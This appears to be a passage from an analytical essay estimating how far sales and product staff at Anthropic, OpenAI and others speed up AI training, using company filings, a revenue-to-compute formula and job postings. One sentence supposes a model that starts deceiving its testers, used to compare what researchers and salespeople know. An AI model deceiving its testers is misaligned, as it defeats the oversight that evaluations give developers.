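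How much of that $4.1 billion customers paid depends on which costs their money covered first. If it first covered the $2.7 billion cost of serving them, $1.9 billion of the $4.6 billion in revenue was left, enough for 46% of the development compute. But salaries, offices and everything else besides training came to about $8.5 billion, more than Anthropic's whole revenue, so if those costs were covered first, customers paid for none of the training. Spreading revenue evenly over all costs gives 36%. Because money is fungible, no accountant could show that any one of these answers is correct.

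By 2026 the choice hardly mattered, because Anthropic kept much more of each sale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. That is about 15% of revenue, compared with Epoch's estimate of about 59% for 2025.

Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That figure is too high for computing alone, since the company's total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion. It is probably the full research budget, including salaries. If so, about $4.9 billion of operating expenses was left for sales, marketing, administration and everything else.

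Subtracting the $2.4 billion serving cost from the compute bill leaves roughly $6.5 billion for developing models. This is consistent with Downing (2026), who estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of the compute. Customers covered all of the $6.5 billion if Anthropic paid for training straight after serving, and 89% if it paid for training last, so that the entire $0.7 billion operating loss fell on training.

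The earlier example of the account executive with the $5 million bank contract assumed that the bank cost $3 million to serve and that $1 million of the rest went to training compute. At Anthropic's average serving cost for the first half of 2026, the bank would instead cost about $0.7 million to serve. If the company spread the other $4.3 million over its remaining costs in the usual proportions, about $1.9 million would go to compute for developing models.

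A bank that negotiated a large discount and used the models heavily would leave much less than the average suggests. Still, an account executive could once have argued that serving the customer used up most of the money, but that defence is weak at these margins. A better defence is that the contribution is small. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic would spend about $13 billion a year on development compute, and $1.9 million is about one part in 7,000 of that.

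### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Customers therefore covered 38% of OpenAI's costs, almost the same share as at Anthropic that year, but the shortfall left to investors was more than two and a half times Anthropic's. The share covered by Anthropic's customers then rose from 36% to 96% within nine months, so OpenAI's 2025 figure may be a poor guide to who pays its costs now.

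OpenAI's customers and investors also overlap. About 9% of its 2025 revenue came from two investors, Microsoft ($303 million) and SoftBank ($867 million). OpenAI paid about half of its total costs to Microsoft, which supplies most of its computing. Those payments were far larger than Microsoft's spending on OpenAI's services.

Anthropic has similar ties. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). All three also invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it. A salesperson at Amazon who persuades a bank to use Claude through Amazon's marketplace may therefore help pay for Anthropic's training without working for Anthropic. If revenue is what matters, that person's contribution could be as large as the account executive's.

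At the smaller Chinese companies, customers paid for very little. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI took these figures from their prospectuses:

| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for developing models | $142 million | $183 million |
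| Inference | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | $86 million | $48 million |

Revenue covered 17% of MiniMax's expenses and 9% of Z.ai's. After paying for inference, MiniMax had $15 million left and Z.ai had $18 million. Even if all of that had gone into developing models, it would have paid for only about a tenth of either company's compute.

A single contract matters more at a small company, so a salesperson at Z.ai is not necessarily less complicit than one at Anthropic. A $5 million contract would have added nearly a fifth to Z.ai's revenue for the half-year but barely changed Anthropic's.

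### Advertising at Google and Meta

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both earn most of their revenue from advertising and use some of it to train AI models. When a Google employee sells search advertising to a shoe shop, the shop's payments can help pay to train Gemini, Google's family of AI models, even if the employee never works on it. Some advertising money may also reach Anthropic, a rival AI developer, because Google and Amazon, two of the world's biggest sellers of advertising, both own stakes in it.

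If complicity depended only on how much money a person raised, a successful advertising seller at Google could be more complicit than a colleague who sells Gemini to banks. Many people would find that hard to accept. One reply is that the Gemini seller's job depends on the models much more directly, while the advertising job makes sense without new models because Google sold search advertising for years before Gemini existed. That reply works if complicity means taking part in a shared project, but it doesn't change what the advertising revenue pays for.

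AI companies also differ in how much they depend on their AI sales staff. If everyone who sells Gemini resigned, Google could go on training models with its advertising profits. Anthropic sells no advertising, and Rijo found no sign in the filing that it plans to. Its commercial staff bring in its only large stream of income, so over the long run its training depends on them more than training at Google or Meta depends on the people who sell AI there.

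### Commitments to buy compute

The contracts that frontier AI companies sign for future computing commit them to renting or leasing a certain amount. The reported total of Anthropic's commitments rose very fast in the autumn of 2026:

- In late September, Reuters reported from a draft of the filing that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade.
- In late October, Fried quoted the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who put the commitments at $637 billion.
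- On 2 November, Anthropic itself gave a total of about $895.4 billion.

Some of this increase comes from different ways of counting. The October filing left the total blank, so readers had to add up the contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion. But the company has also signed many new contracts. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that purchase commitments, which exclude leases, had grown to about $314 billion by the third quarter of 2026, from $55 billion nine months earlier.

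Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these commitments. About 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft, or about $414 billion, either can't be cancelled or must be paid however little computing Anthropic uses. Under the Google contract, for example, Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than it promised. The agreement with Elon Musk's SpaceX could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion by the end of 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

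These contracts make the company depend on future sales. About $70 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than those commitments, before salaries are counted. The company can draw on investors' money for a while, but not for the full term of contracts that run for up to 20 years. Kahn reports that it told investors in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". By June 2026 its customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of services.

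The effect of an individual sale is less obvious. Anthropic has to pay Google whether or not the bank signs, so a sale next month may only help pay for chips that the company would have rented anyway. An account executive could fairly say that executives decided to rent them without consulting the sales team about any particular bank, but those executives signed because they expected the team to keep selling. Unexpected demand can also lead Anthropic to add compute quickly. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but Deutscher explains that demand for hardware exceeded its plans in the third quarter, so it had to buy at a premium. That short-term compute cost $5.0 billion, though some of it presumably served customers rather than training.

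The contracts also leave open how the company will use the computing, since many of the same chips can train models or run them. If Anthropic wanted to slow down training, it would still have to pay for the chips, and it could afford that more easily if customers were paying to use them. If sales were weak, the company might feel that it had to train a better model quickly to win customers back. The size of the commitments shows that Anthropic needs revenue, but not that it has to spend the revenue on faster training.

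### Paying for training and making it possible

Matching the bank's payment to a training run depends on which bills one chooses to count first, so better records would not help. Accounts also record only what happened, so they can't show what a company would have done without its customers.

Anthropic ended 2025 with more than four times that year's revenue in cash and short-term investments. On paper, it could have lost every customer that year and still paid for all its training. But investors might not have invested if there had been no customers. They hope to earn their money back from later sales, so it is partly an advance on what commercial staff will sell. In 2024, when revenue covered only 11% of expenses, an account executive may have contributed most to training by helping produce a sales figure that impressed investors. Investors and customers may also both have come because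 the models were good, and would have come in similar numbers whoever did the selling.

The same problem remains now that customers cover nearly all the costs. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September 2026, including a credit line, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would last about two years without revenue, though lenders might withdraw the credit and suppliers might demand payment sooner. So customers are paying for today's training, but Anthropic could continue without them in the short run.

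## Economic models: how extra revenue changes the pace of training

Ten million dollars of sales might bring an AI company's training forward by about three hours. Most of the assumptions behind that estimate are guesses, and changing two of them gives results from 14 minutes to almost a day. A rough figure is still useful because nobody can work one out from the companies' accounts.

### The compute feedback loop, step by step

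Suppose Anthropic releases a model that writes software well enough for banks to pay for it. The banks' payments first cover the cost of running the model. Anthropic spends part of the remainder on developing the next model, and uses its sales growth to attract more investment. It uses the money to rent chips, which its researchers use for experiments and training runs. If these produce a better model, the banks buy more of it and the compute feedback loop begins again.

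The revenue in this loop has grown extremely fast. These figures for OpenAI and Anthropic together come from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*:

| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth rate since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

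You and Bye add the two companies together because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. The total is inexact because the companies count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of similar sales. Before 2026 that cut was 20%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Growth may have slowed during 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months, to about $55 billion, and took around four months to double again.

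Spending on compute has risen quickly too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Revenue and compute could rise together without one causing the other. You and Bye distinguish revenue growth that comes from better models from growth that comes from diffusion, as more people adopt existing models. They think revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Revenue has also grown in bursts. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, then ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed again. The burst in 2026 may have come from coding agents, which became good enough for many more customers around the end of 2025. If revenue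 depends on crossing thresholds like these, a little extra compute might add no revenue until it helps a model cross the next one.

The loop can also work against a company. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that Anthropic has promised to buy so much compute that its annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Williams thinks demand for Anthropic's products might be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay.

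### Forecasts that use revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a model that links revenue to automation. The group uses it to estimate when a company will have an "Automated Coder", AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its three methods starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the score is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend that curve and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first reached the milestone. Their other two methods, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can do and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar dates.

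This method uses revenue as a measure of capability. In the model, extra revenue doesn't buy extra compute, so a salesperson who closed another deal would not bring the Automated Coder any closer. The forecasters acknowledge that their curve leaves out profit margins and the share of compute that goes to inference, both of which strongly affect how much a sale contributes to training. The wider model does simulate the leading company's training run, partly to predict the effects of government restrictions on compute. Someone who already knew how much compute a sale paid for could use that wider model to convert the compute into time.

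Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* introduces a model of the whole economy that combines research on how compute improves AI with theories of economic growth. The model addresses how much investment AI will attract and how fast AI will automate work. A single company's sales team is much too small to appear in such a model.

### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

People began to argue about a similar question soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. In the comments on his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a critic argued that ChatGPT alone had as much effect as a $10 billion investment in AI capabilities research, because it had set off a race between Google and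 Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano objected that even without ChatGPT, people would soon have found out what language models could do, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they had thought. The critic put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made an extra $10 billion a rise of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that such a rise could bring artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what human minds can) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. The critic said 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the money ChatGPT attracted seemed to go more directly into general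 AI than most investment did. Another commenter thought the investment totals looked inflated.

These were guesses in a comment thread, and nobody can check them against a 2023 without ChatGPT. But if releasing ChatGPT, by far the most successful AI product of its time, sped up AI development by between one week and four months, an ordinary contract with a bank probably speeds it up by hours at most.

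### Gross profit and new capital

A sale can add to training in two ways. The first is through gross profit, which is the customer's payment minus the cost of serving that customer. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, expect Anthropic to use its high margins to invest in new models and extend its lead over competitors.

The second way is through investors, who may put in more money because revenue is growing. This extra investment can be larger than the revenue from the sale itself, since investors also pay for the sales they expect in later years.

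Anthropic's first big building programme shows how this can work. It announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips in November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for chips that a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. The lenders expect to be repaid from Anthropic's lease payments, which depend on its future customers. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders supplied the other $4.5 billion without that promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest.

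Much of this borrowing came before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so lenders did not base it on past sales alone. Epoch AI thinks the later growth makes lenders more confident and lets Anthropic commit to buying more. That growth could also make borrowing cheaper. If a longer record of sales had cut the interest rate on that $4.5 billion by one percentage point, Anthropic's side would have saved $45 million a year.

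Some suppliers tie compute to sales more directly. Broadcom said in a securities filing that Anthropic's use of additional compute depends on its continued commercial success (*Anthropic announces deal with Google, Broadcom, says revenue has tripled*, April 2026). The same month, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over a decade (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026).

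It is very hard to say how much capital one more dollar of sales attracts. In the first half of 2026, investors put in an average of more than $6 for every dollar of Anthropic's revenue, but no investor decides how much to put in because of a single customer, such as a bank. At a company with as much unspent cash as Anthropic, a further sale might add no capital for training, whereas a start-up's first large customer might persuade investors to fund an entire model.

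### A worked example

This formula combines the two channels:

added training money = R × a × (m × s + k)

Here "training" covers all the compute for developing models, including experiments. The inputs for a salesperson at Anthropic in 2025 are:

- **R = $10 million**, the sales that the person brings in over a year. This is an assumption, but not an outlandish one, since Epoch AI puts revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI.
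- **a = 0.2**, the part of those sales that the company would not have made otherwise. This is an assumption.
- **m = 0.4**, the gross margin, meaning the share of revenue left after serving customers. This is Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025.
- **s = 0.6**, the share of gross profit that the company spends on training. This is an assumption.
- **k = 0.5**, the new capital for training that investors add for each extra dollar of revenue. This is a guess, and the weakest of the five inputs.

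Multiplying R by a gives $2 million of sales that depended on this person. Each of those dollars adds 74 cents to training, with 24 cents from gross profit (0.4 × 0.6) and 50 cents from investors. The total is $1.48 million, of which $1 million comes from investors.

The $1.48 million is 0.036% of Anthropic's 2025 training budget of about $4.1 billion. If budgets triple every year, as OpenAI's spending on compute has, they grow by about 0.0125% an hour, so an extra 0.036% puts the company about 3 hours ahead of where it would have been. The same conversion gives 7 to 16 days for the 2% to 5% rise in the ChatGPT argument, close to Christiano's one to two weeks.

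An engineer who makes training 1% more efficient lets the company get 1% more out of the same compute. If a is again 0.2, the company would have made four fifths of this improvement without the engineer. The other fifth is worth 0.2% of the budget, or $8.2 million, and brings training forward by about 16 hours. The engineer therefore has more than five times the salesperson's effect, before counting differences such as how much control each has over what the company builds.

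A larger deal reverses the order. Under the same assumptions, a salesperson who brings in $100 million adds $14.8 million to training and moves it forward by about 29 hours. The two are equal at about $55 million in sales.

The result also depends on what the engineer improves. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024. If Anthropic's spending followed the same pattern and the engineer made only the final runs 1% more efficient, the gain would be about 1.6 hours, less than the 3 hours from $10 million of sales. So a capabilities job doesn't always speed up training more than a commercial one, even when the salesperson's deals are fairly ordinary.

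The salesperson's lead may not last as long as the engineer's. If the customer renews at the same price while the training budget triples, the added money's share of the budget falls by two-thirds in the second year, and the salesperson's lead shrinks from three hours to about one. It would stay at three hours only if the added money tripled too, which could happen if the customer used the models much more, or if the extra compute helped produce a model that earned more (the feedback loop). The engineer's improvement is worth a percentage of whatever the company spends, so it keeps its value as long as the company uses it.

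### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies k and a and keeps the rest of the example the same. The last column gives the sales at which the salesperson and the engineer have the same effect, provided a is the same for both.

| | a = 0.05 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | Sales needed to match the engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million of sales, k = 0 | 14 minutes | 56 minutes | 2.3 hours | $171 million |
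| $10 million of sales, k = 0.5 | 43 minutes | 2.9 hours | 7.2 hours | $55 million |
| $10 million of sales, k = 1 | 1.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 12 hours | $33 million |
| $10 million of sales, k = 2 | 2.2 hours | 8.7 hours | 22 hours | $18 million |
| Engineer, 1% more efficient | 4 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours | |

The value of a doesn't affect the comparison if both people have the same one, because it multiplies both results. If their values differ, the difference can matter more than anything else. For example, a salesperson with a = 0.5 and k = 0.5 brings training forward by 7.2 hours, more than an engineer with a = 0.05 does.

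Changing k matters even when a is the same for both. If investors ignore extra sales, the salesperson has to bring in $171 million to match the engineer. If they add $2 for training for every extra dollar of revenue, $18 million is enough. The salesperson's contribution is therefore much smaller if investors would fund the company regardless of its sales than if their funding closely follows revenue.

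Comparing a company's total spending on training compute with its total revenue gives a rough check on the 74 cents. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 90 cents on development compute per dollar of revenue, so 74 cents for an extra dollar is believable for that year. In the first half of 2026 the average was only about 40 cents, because revenue had grown much faster than spending on training.

If we use 40 cents instead, with a budget of $13 billion a year that quadruples annually, $10 million of sales moves training forward by only about 23 minutes. A $100 million deal moves it forward by about 4 hours and the engineer by about 13, so the engineer again contributes more, and the salesperson would need to bring in $325 million to match that. A contract of a fixed size speeds up training less as the company grows, though contracts may grow too.

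For commercial staff as a group, the estimated delay is months rather than hours. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 would not have come without them, and the other inputs from the original example stay the same, they would have added about $680 million to training, or 17% of the budget. Without them, the company would have been about two months behind. The right value of a may differ between a whole team and one member, because that member's colleagues might have closed the same deals.

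### When chips are scarce

The formula assumes that a company can turn money into compute whenever it likes, which often wasn't true in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that compute was in short supply and that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. At the higher price, the same $1.48 million buys about 23% less compute. According to Forlini, Anthropic also warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own need for chips first.

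New customers also use chips that researchers want. In the worked example, the $2 million of extra sales requires $1.2 million of inference. If the company can't get more chips, training might at first lose all of that compute, nearly as much as the $1.48 million the formula adds. But the company keeps the money it would have spent on extra chips and can use it for training later.

Companies don't always take the compute from training, though. Axios reports that Anthropic has limited how much customers can use its models at busy times, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much compute. Also, when a customer such as a bank uses Claude through a cloud company, the chips that serve it may be outside Anthropic's control, so Anthropic might have been unable to use them for research anyway.

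For now, rich AI companies can outbid other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and revenue helps them take a larger share. But if they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's chip supply. More revenue would then speed up training mainly by encouraging chip makers to expand, which takes longer than renting existing chips.

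### When the customer comes from a rival

A sale can be new revenue for one company without adding to the industry's total. Suppose the $2 million of extra sales in the example all comes from a rival with the same margins, spending habits and investors. The company gains $1.48 million for training and the rival loses the same amount. If only half of the extra sales comes from the rival, the industry gains $0.74 million for training.

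The industry's total spending on training can even fall when one company wins sales from a rival. If the rival would have put 90 cents of each sales dollar into training and the winner puts in 40 cents, moving $2 million of sales to the winner cuts the total by $1 million. The total rises if the winner spends more of each dollar on training than the rival would have.

The same total can also have different effects depending on who spends it. If the winner already has the best models, the extra money may help it build something nobody has built before, whereas the rival might have spent it on catching up. The account executive may be right that winning the bank's contract for a careful company takes business away from a careless one, but if the careful company is also in the lead, the sale could still make the most capable models arrive sooner.

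## Job duties, knowledge and control: commercial and capabilities staff compared

A product manager for a coding tool may have more say over what the next model is good at than some of the engineers who train it. Measuring everyone's work in hours of training progress is therefore not enough to judge blame, which also depends on what people know, decide and gain. Job postings are useful evidence on all three, though employers write them to attract applicants and may exaggerate a job's influence.

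### Five jobs at two companies

The account executive in Anthropic's *Strategic Account Executive, Asset & Wealth Management* (2026) has an individual revenue target and works on a deal until the customer is using Claude in daily work. OpenAI wants its banking salespeople to have met annual targets above $2 million in earlier jobs. In *Strategic Account Executive, Investment Banking & Capital Markets*, Anthropic asks for experience with six- and seven-figure deals, so the $5 million bank contract in the earlier examples is plausible but large.

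Claude has tens of millions of users, according to Anthropic's *Product Manager, Growth*, so a growth product manager's small change to a sign-up page can reach far more people than an account executive will ever meet. The manager described in OpenAI's *Product Manager, Self-Serve Business Growth Lead* also works with the sales team to move small business customers to larger contracts.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programs that use an AI model to write, run and correct software with little supervision. Anthropic's *Product Manager, Claude Code Model Performance* (2026) lists duties that include planning model launches, building tests of how well models code, and working with researchers to define how a new model should behave. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Codex* (2025) describes a team that both builds the product and trains the model, fitting each to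 the other.

Post-training researchers further train pre-trained models, for example to use tools or complete long tasks. Staff in OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Codex* role use what product teams learn about users to improve models, and help decide what goes into major training runs.

The pretraining engineer keeps the first stage of training running. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* describes this work as fixing hardware and software faults, shortening each training step, and being on call during model launches.

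The table compares the five jobs. A "step" is a decision that someone else must make before the work can improve a model. Entries with "probably" are inferences from the job's duties.

| | Account executive | Growth product manager | Coding-agent product manager | Post-training researcher | Pretraining engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps to a new model | At least three | At least three through money, fewer through user data | One | None or one | None |
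| Knowledge of the risks | Public information | Public information | Also sees failures in tests and use | Also works with safety staff | Also sees test results during training |
| Knowledge of unreleased models | Probably what the company tells sales staff | Probably enough to plan for launches | Prepares their launch | Trains them | Trains them |
| Aim of the work | More revenue and use | More users who stay and pay | A better product and better coding models | More capable and reliable models | Better models and faster training |
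| Say over training | Passes on requests | Little | Helps choose goals | Helps choose goals and contents | Chooses methods |
| Say over release | Can press for a date | Launches features | Helps judge whether a model is ready for the product | Helps judge whether improvements are ready | Probably little |
| Ease of undoing | Contract can end, but spent money stays spent | Features are easy to remove, habits less so | Tests may guide later models | Methods outlast the model | Methods outlast the model |
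| Gain from growth | Commission and equity | Equity | Equity | Equity | Equity |

The account executive and the researchers differ most in how closely they work with the model, how much they know about unreleased models and how much say they have over training. All five employees can know the public arguments about risk and can profit from the company's growth. Despite having a product job, the coding-agent product manager is closer to the researchers than to the account executive on most rows.

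The account executive's work contributes to training in three steps: the customer decides to pay, the executives decide to spend some of the money on training, and the researchers decide how to use it. The coding-agent product manager needs to persuade only the researchers. A post-training researcher may need colleagues to accept an improvement for a major run, while the pretraining engineer works on a run that somebody has already approved.

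The two capabilities jobs might also differ in how much they speed up AI. In its 2024 guide, 80,000 Hours thought that making models larger, with more compute and data, contributed most, and that post-training was less likely to contribute directly. That ranking looks less secure now, because OpenAI describes its Codex research team, which is part of post-training, as the place "where new model capabilities get made".

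### What they know

Ignorance of the risks is a poor excuse for any of the five. Even for a sales job, Anthropic's *Enterprise Account Executive, Tech* (2026) asks for someone who feels strongly that companies should develop frontier AI safely. Anthropic's growth manager must balance quick product changes against the company's commitment to safety. In a posting for a design manager in consumer growth, OpenAI says safety matters more to it than "unfettered growth". Applicants can learn from these postings that the company sees a danger, but not whether its precautions work.

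Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk in Anthropic's share filing, but describes the company's core business plan in it as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Account executives who read the filing would know roughly what they are helping to pay for, but would learn less about its dangers.

Commercial staff would know much less than capabilities staff about a particular unreleased model. Pretraining engineers build the systems that monitor and test a model while it trains. Anthropic's reinforcement learning researchers, who train models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, work closely with its alignment staff and its frontier red team, which probes models for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model starts deceiving its testers in March and the company tells its sales staff in June. The researchers have three months to object, while an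 account executive may spend those months promising customers the new model. The researchers' earlier knowledge makes them more responsible under Lepora and Goodin's account, which counts what a person knew or should have known.

Staff who know more about the risks don't necessarily worry more about them. 80,000 Hours warns that people at these companies can come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, without having heard a good argument for doing so. This could happen as easily to a researcher who sees alarming test results every week as to a salesperson who never sees any.

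### What they decide

Working closely on training is different from having control over it. A pretraining engineer works as closely on a new model as anyone, but much of the job is keeping a training run working. The engineer's priorities can change daily depending on what the model needs, and the engineer may have little influence over what the company wants the model for. A product manager for a coding agent doesn't have to work on training runs, but can tell researchers which failures matter most and build the test for whether they have fixed them.

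Anthropic's coding-agent product manager has some power over release, but the listed duties include no authority to waive or extend the company's safety tests. The manager defines "readiness criteria" for launches in Claude Code, which might concern bugs, speed or how well the model works for developers. The manager can make an early launch easier or delay one by choosing how strict these criteria are.

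Senior researchers can also lack control over computing power. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under control. 80,000 Hours recounts that several senior members left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team hadn't received that compute. If they couldn't get compute the company had promised them, an account executive is very unlikely to be able to direct the proceeds of a sale towards safety.

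Refusing to work has more effect in some jobs than in others. Anthropic tells applicants for the pretraining job that the knowledge they build up is hard to transfer, so an engineer who refuses to work on a run may be difficult to replace quickly. If an account executive refuses to sell to a bank, the company usually still has plenty of other customers.

Employees have far more power together than alone. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who regained control after employees threatened to leave. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors. Commercial staff could use this power to demand more caution or to resist it.

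### What they intend and what they can undo

Only three of the five jobs include improving models. The pretraining engineer's comes closest to aiming at speed, since its listed duties include shortening training steps. That need not mean rushing, because a company could use the time saved to run more safety tests.

The bank can undo only part of the account executive's work by cancelling. Later payments would stop, but the company may already have trained a model with the compute that earlier payments bought. The researchers' methods last longer, because colleagues can reuse them after the company retires the model. A product manager's tests can also last, if researchers keep using them to choose between new models. Someone who stops selling therefore leaves less behind than someone who stops doing research, although neither can take back what they have already contributed.

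### What they gain

Each range below comes from a single posting or combines several for the same kind of job. The ranges exclude equity, meaning shares in the company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account executive | $290,000 to $450,000, including target commission | $189,000 to $240,000, plus commission |
| Growth product manager | $385,000 to $460,000 | $293,000 to $385,000 |
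| Coding-agent product manager | $285,000 to $460,000 | $255,000 to $325,000 |
| Post-training researcher | $340,000 to $560,000 | $380,000 to $500,000 |
| Pretraining engineer | $350,000 to $850,000 | |

OpenAI's pay range for growth jobs includes the pay advertised in *Product Manager, Premium Subscriptions*, a job that involves getting ChatGPT subscribers to use their plans and keep paying. The lower end of Anthropic's range for coding-agent product managers comes from *Product Manager, Claude Code*. Anthropic's range for pretraining engineers comes from *Research Engineer*, and its maximum is $290,000 higher than the maximum in an older advertisement for the same job.

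Pay doesn't clearly separate commercial from capabilities staff. Anthropic's growth product manager starts at $385,000, more than the $350,000 minimum for a post-training engineer in a July posting by Anthropic (2026). Only the pretraining engineer's maximum is far higher than the others. If high pay makes it harder to excuse staying in a harmful job, that applies to nearly everyone in the table.

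Account executives' equity may be worth more than their commission, even though commission looks like a special incentive to ignore risk. Suppose an account executive has target pay of $400,000, half of it commission, and holds $2 million of shares. A 10% rise in the share price would be worth as much as a year's commission. Shares also let engineers profit when account executives sell more, and let account executives profit when engineers build a good model.

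Commission depends on a salesperson's own deals, so it can tempt them to promise too much or press for an early release. Equity gives staff some reason to be careful, because the company's value would suffer if a rushed model caused a scandal, but this applies only to dangers that investors would notice in time.

Equity can also keep people in a job they think they should leave, an effect usually called "golden handcuffs". 80,000 Hours notes that pay packages often reward people for staying through their first few years. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used departing employees' equity to make them sign agreements not to criticise the company. Employees can also give their shares away, and Anthropic offers to match these donations. Someone who donates most of their shares has less to gain from the company's growth than a colleague in the same job who keeps them.

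### When commercial work improves the models directly

Commercial staff do not train models, but their work can improve them in ways other than raising revenue, most obviously by supplying users' data. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on new chats and coding sessions from free, Pro and Max accounts if the user allowed it. Existing users saw a notice with the permission already switched on and had to switch it off to refuse. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. ChatGPT has a similar setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", which personal users can turn off. Both companies may also train on conversations that users rate with a thumbs up or down.

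Neither company trains on business customers' data by default, so an account executive who signs up a bank usually brings in revenue but no training data. A growth product manager who attracts free users may bring in training data, but those users pay nothing and use compute, so the manager might seem to slow training down if we look only at the company's accounts.

One more user among tens of millions makes almost no difference to training, and researchers discard many conversations. The design of the permission screen could matter much more. If a company has 20 million active users and a product manager's new wording raises the share who agree from 50% to 65%, researchers gain access to 3 million more people's conversations. Whoever makes that change is doing something close to capabilities work, even if they think of it as improving a settings page. But the same data can help safety staff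 recognise misuse, so not all of the extra conversations add to the danger.

Companies also use their products to find out what a model gets wrong. Engineers in OpenAI's *Applied AI Engineer, Codex Core Agent* role study failures in real use and build systems that bring data from real tasks into testing and research. Test results show researchers what to work on, though testing alone doesn't change a model.

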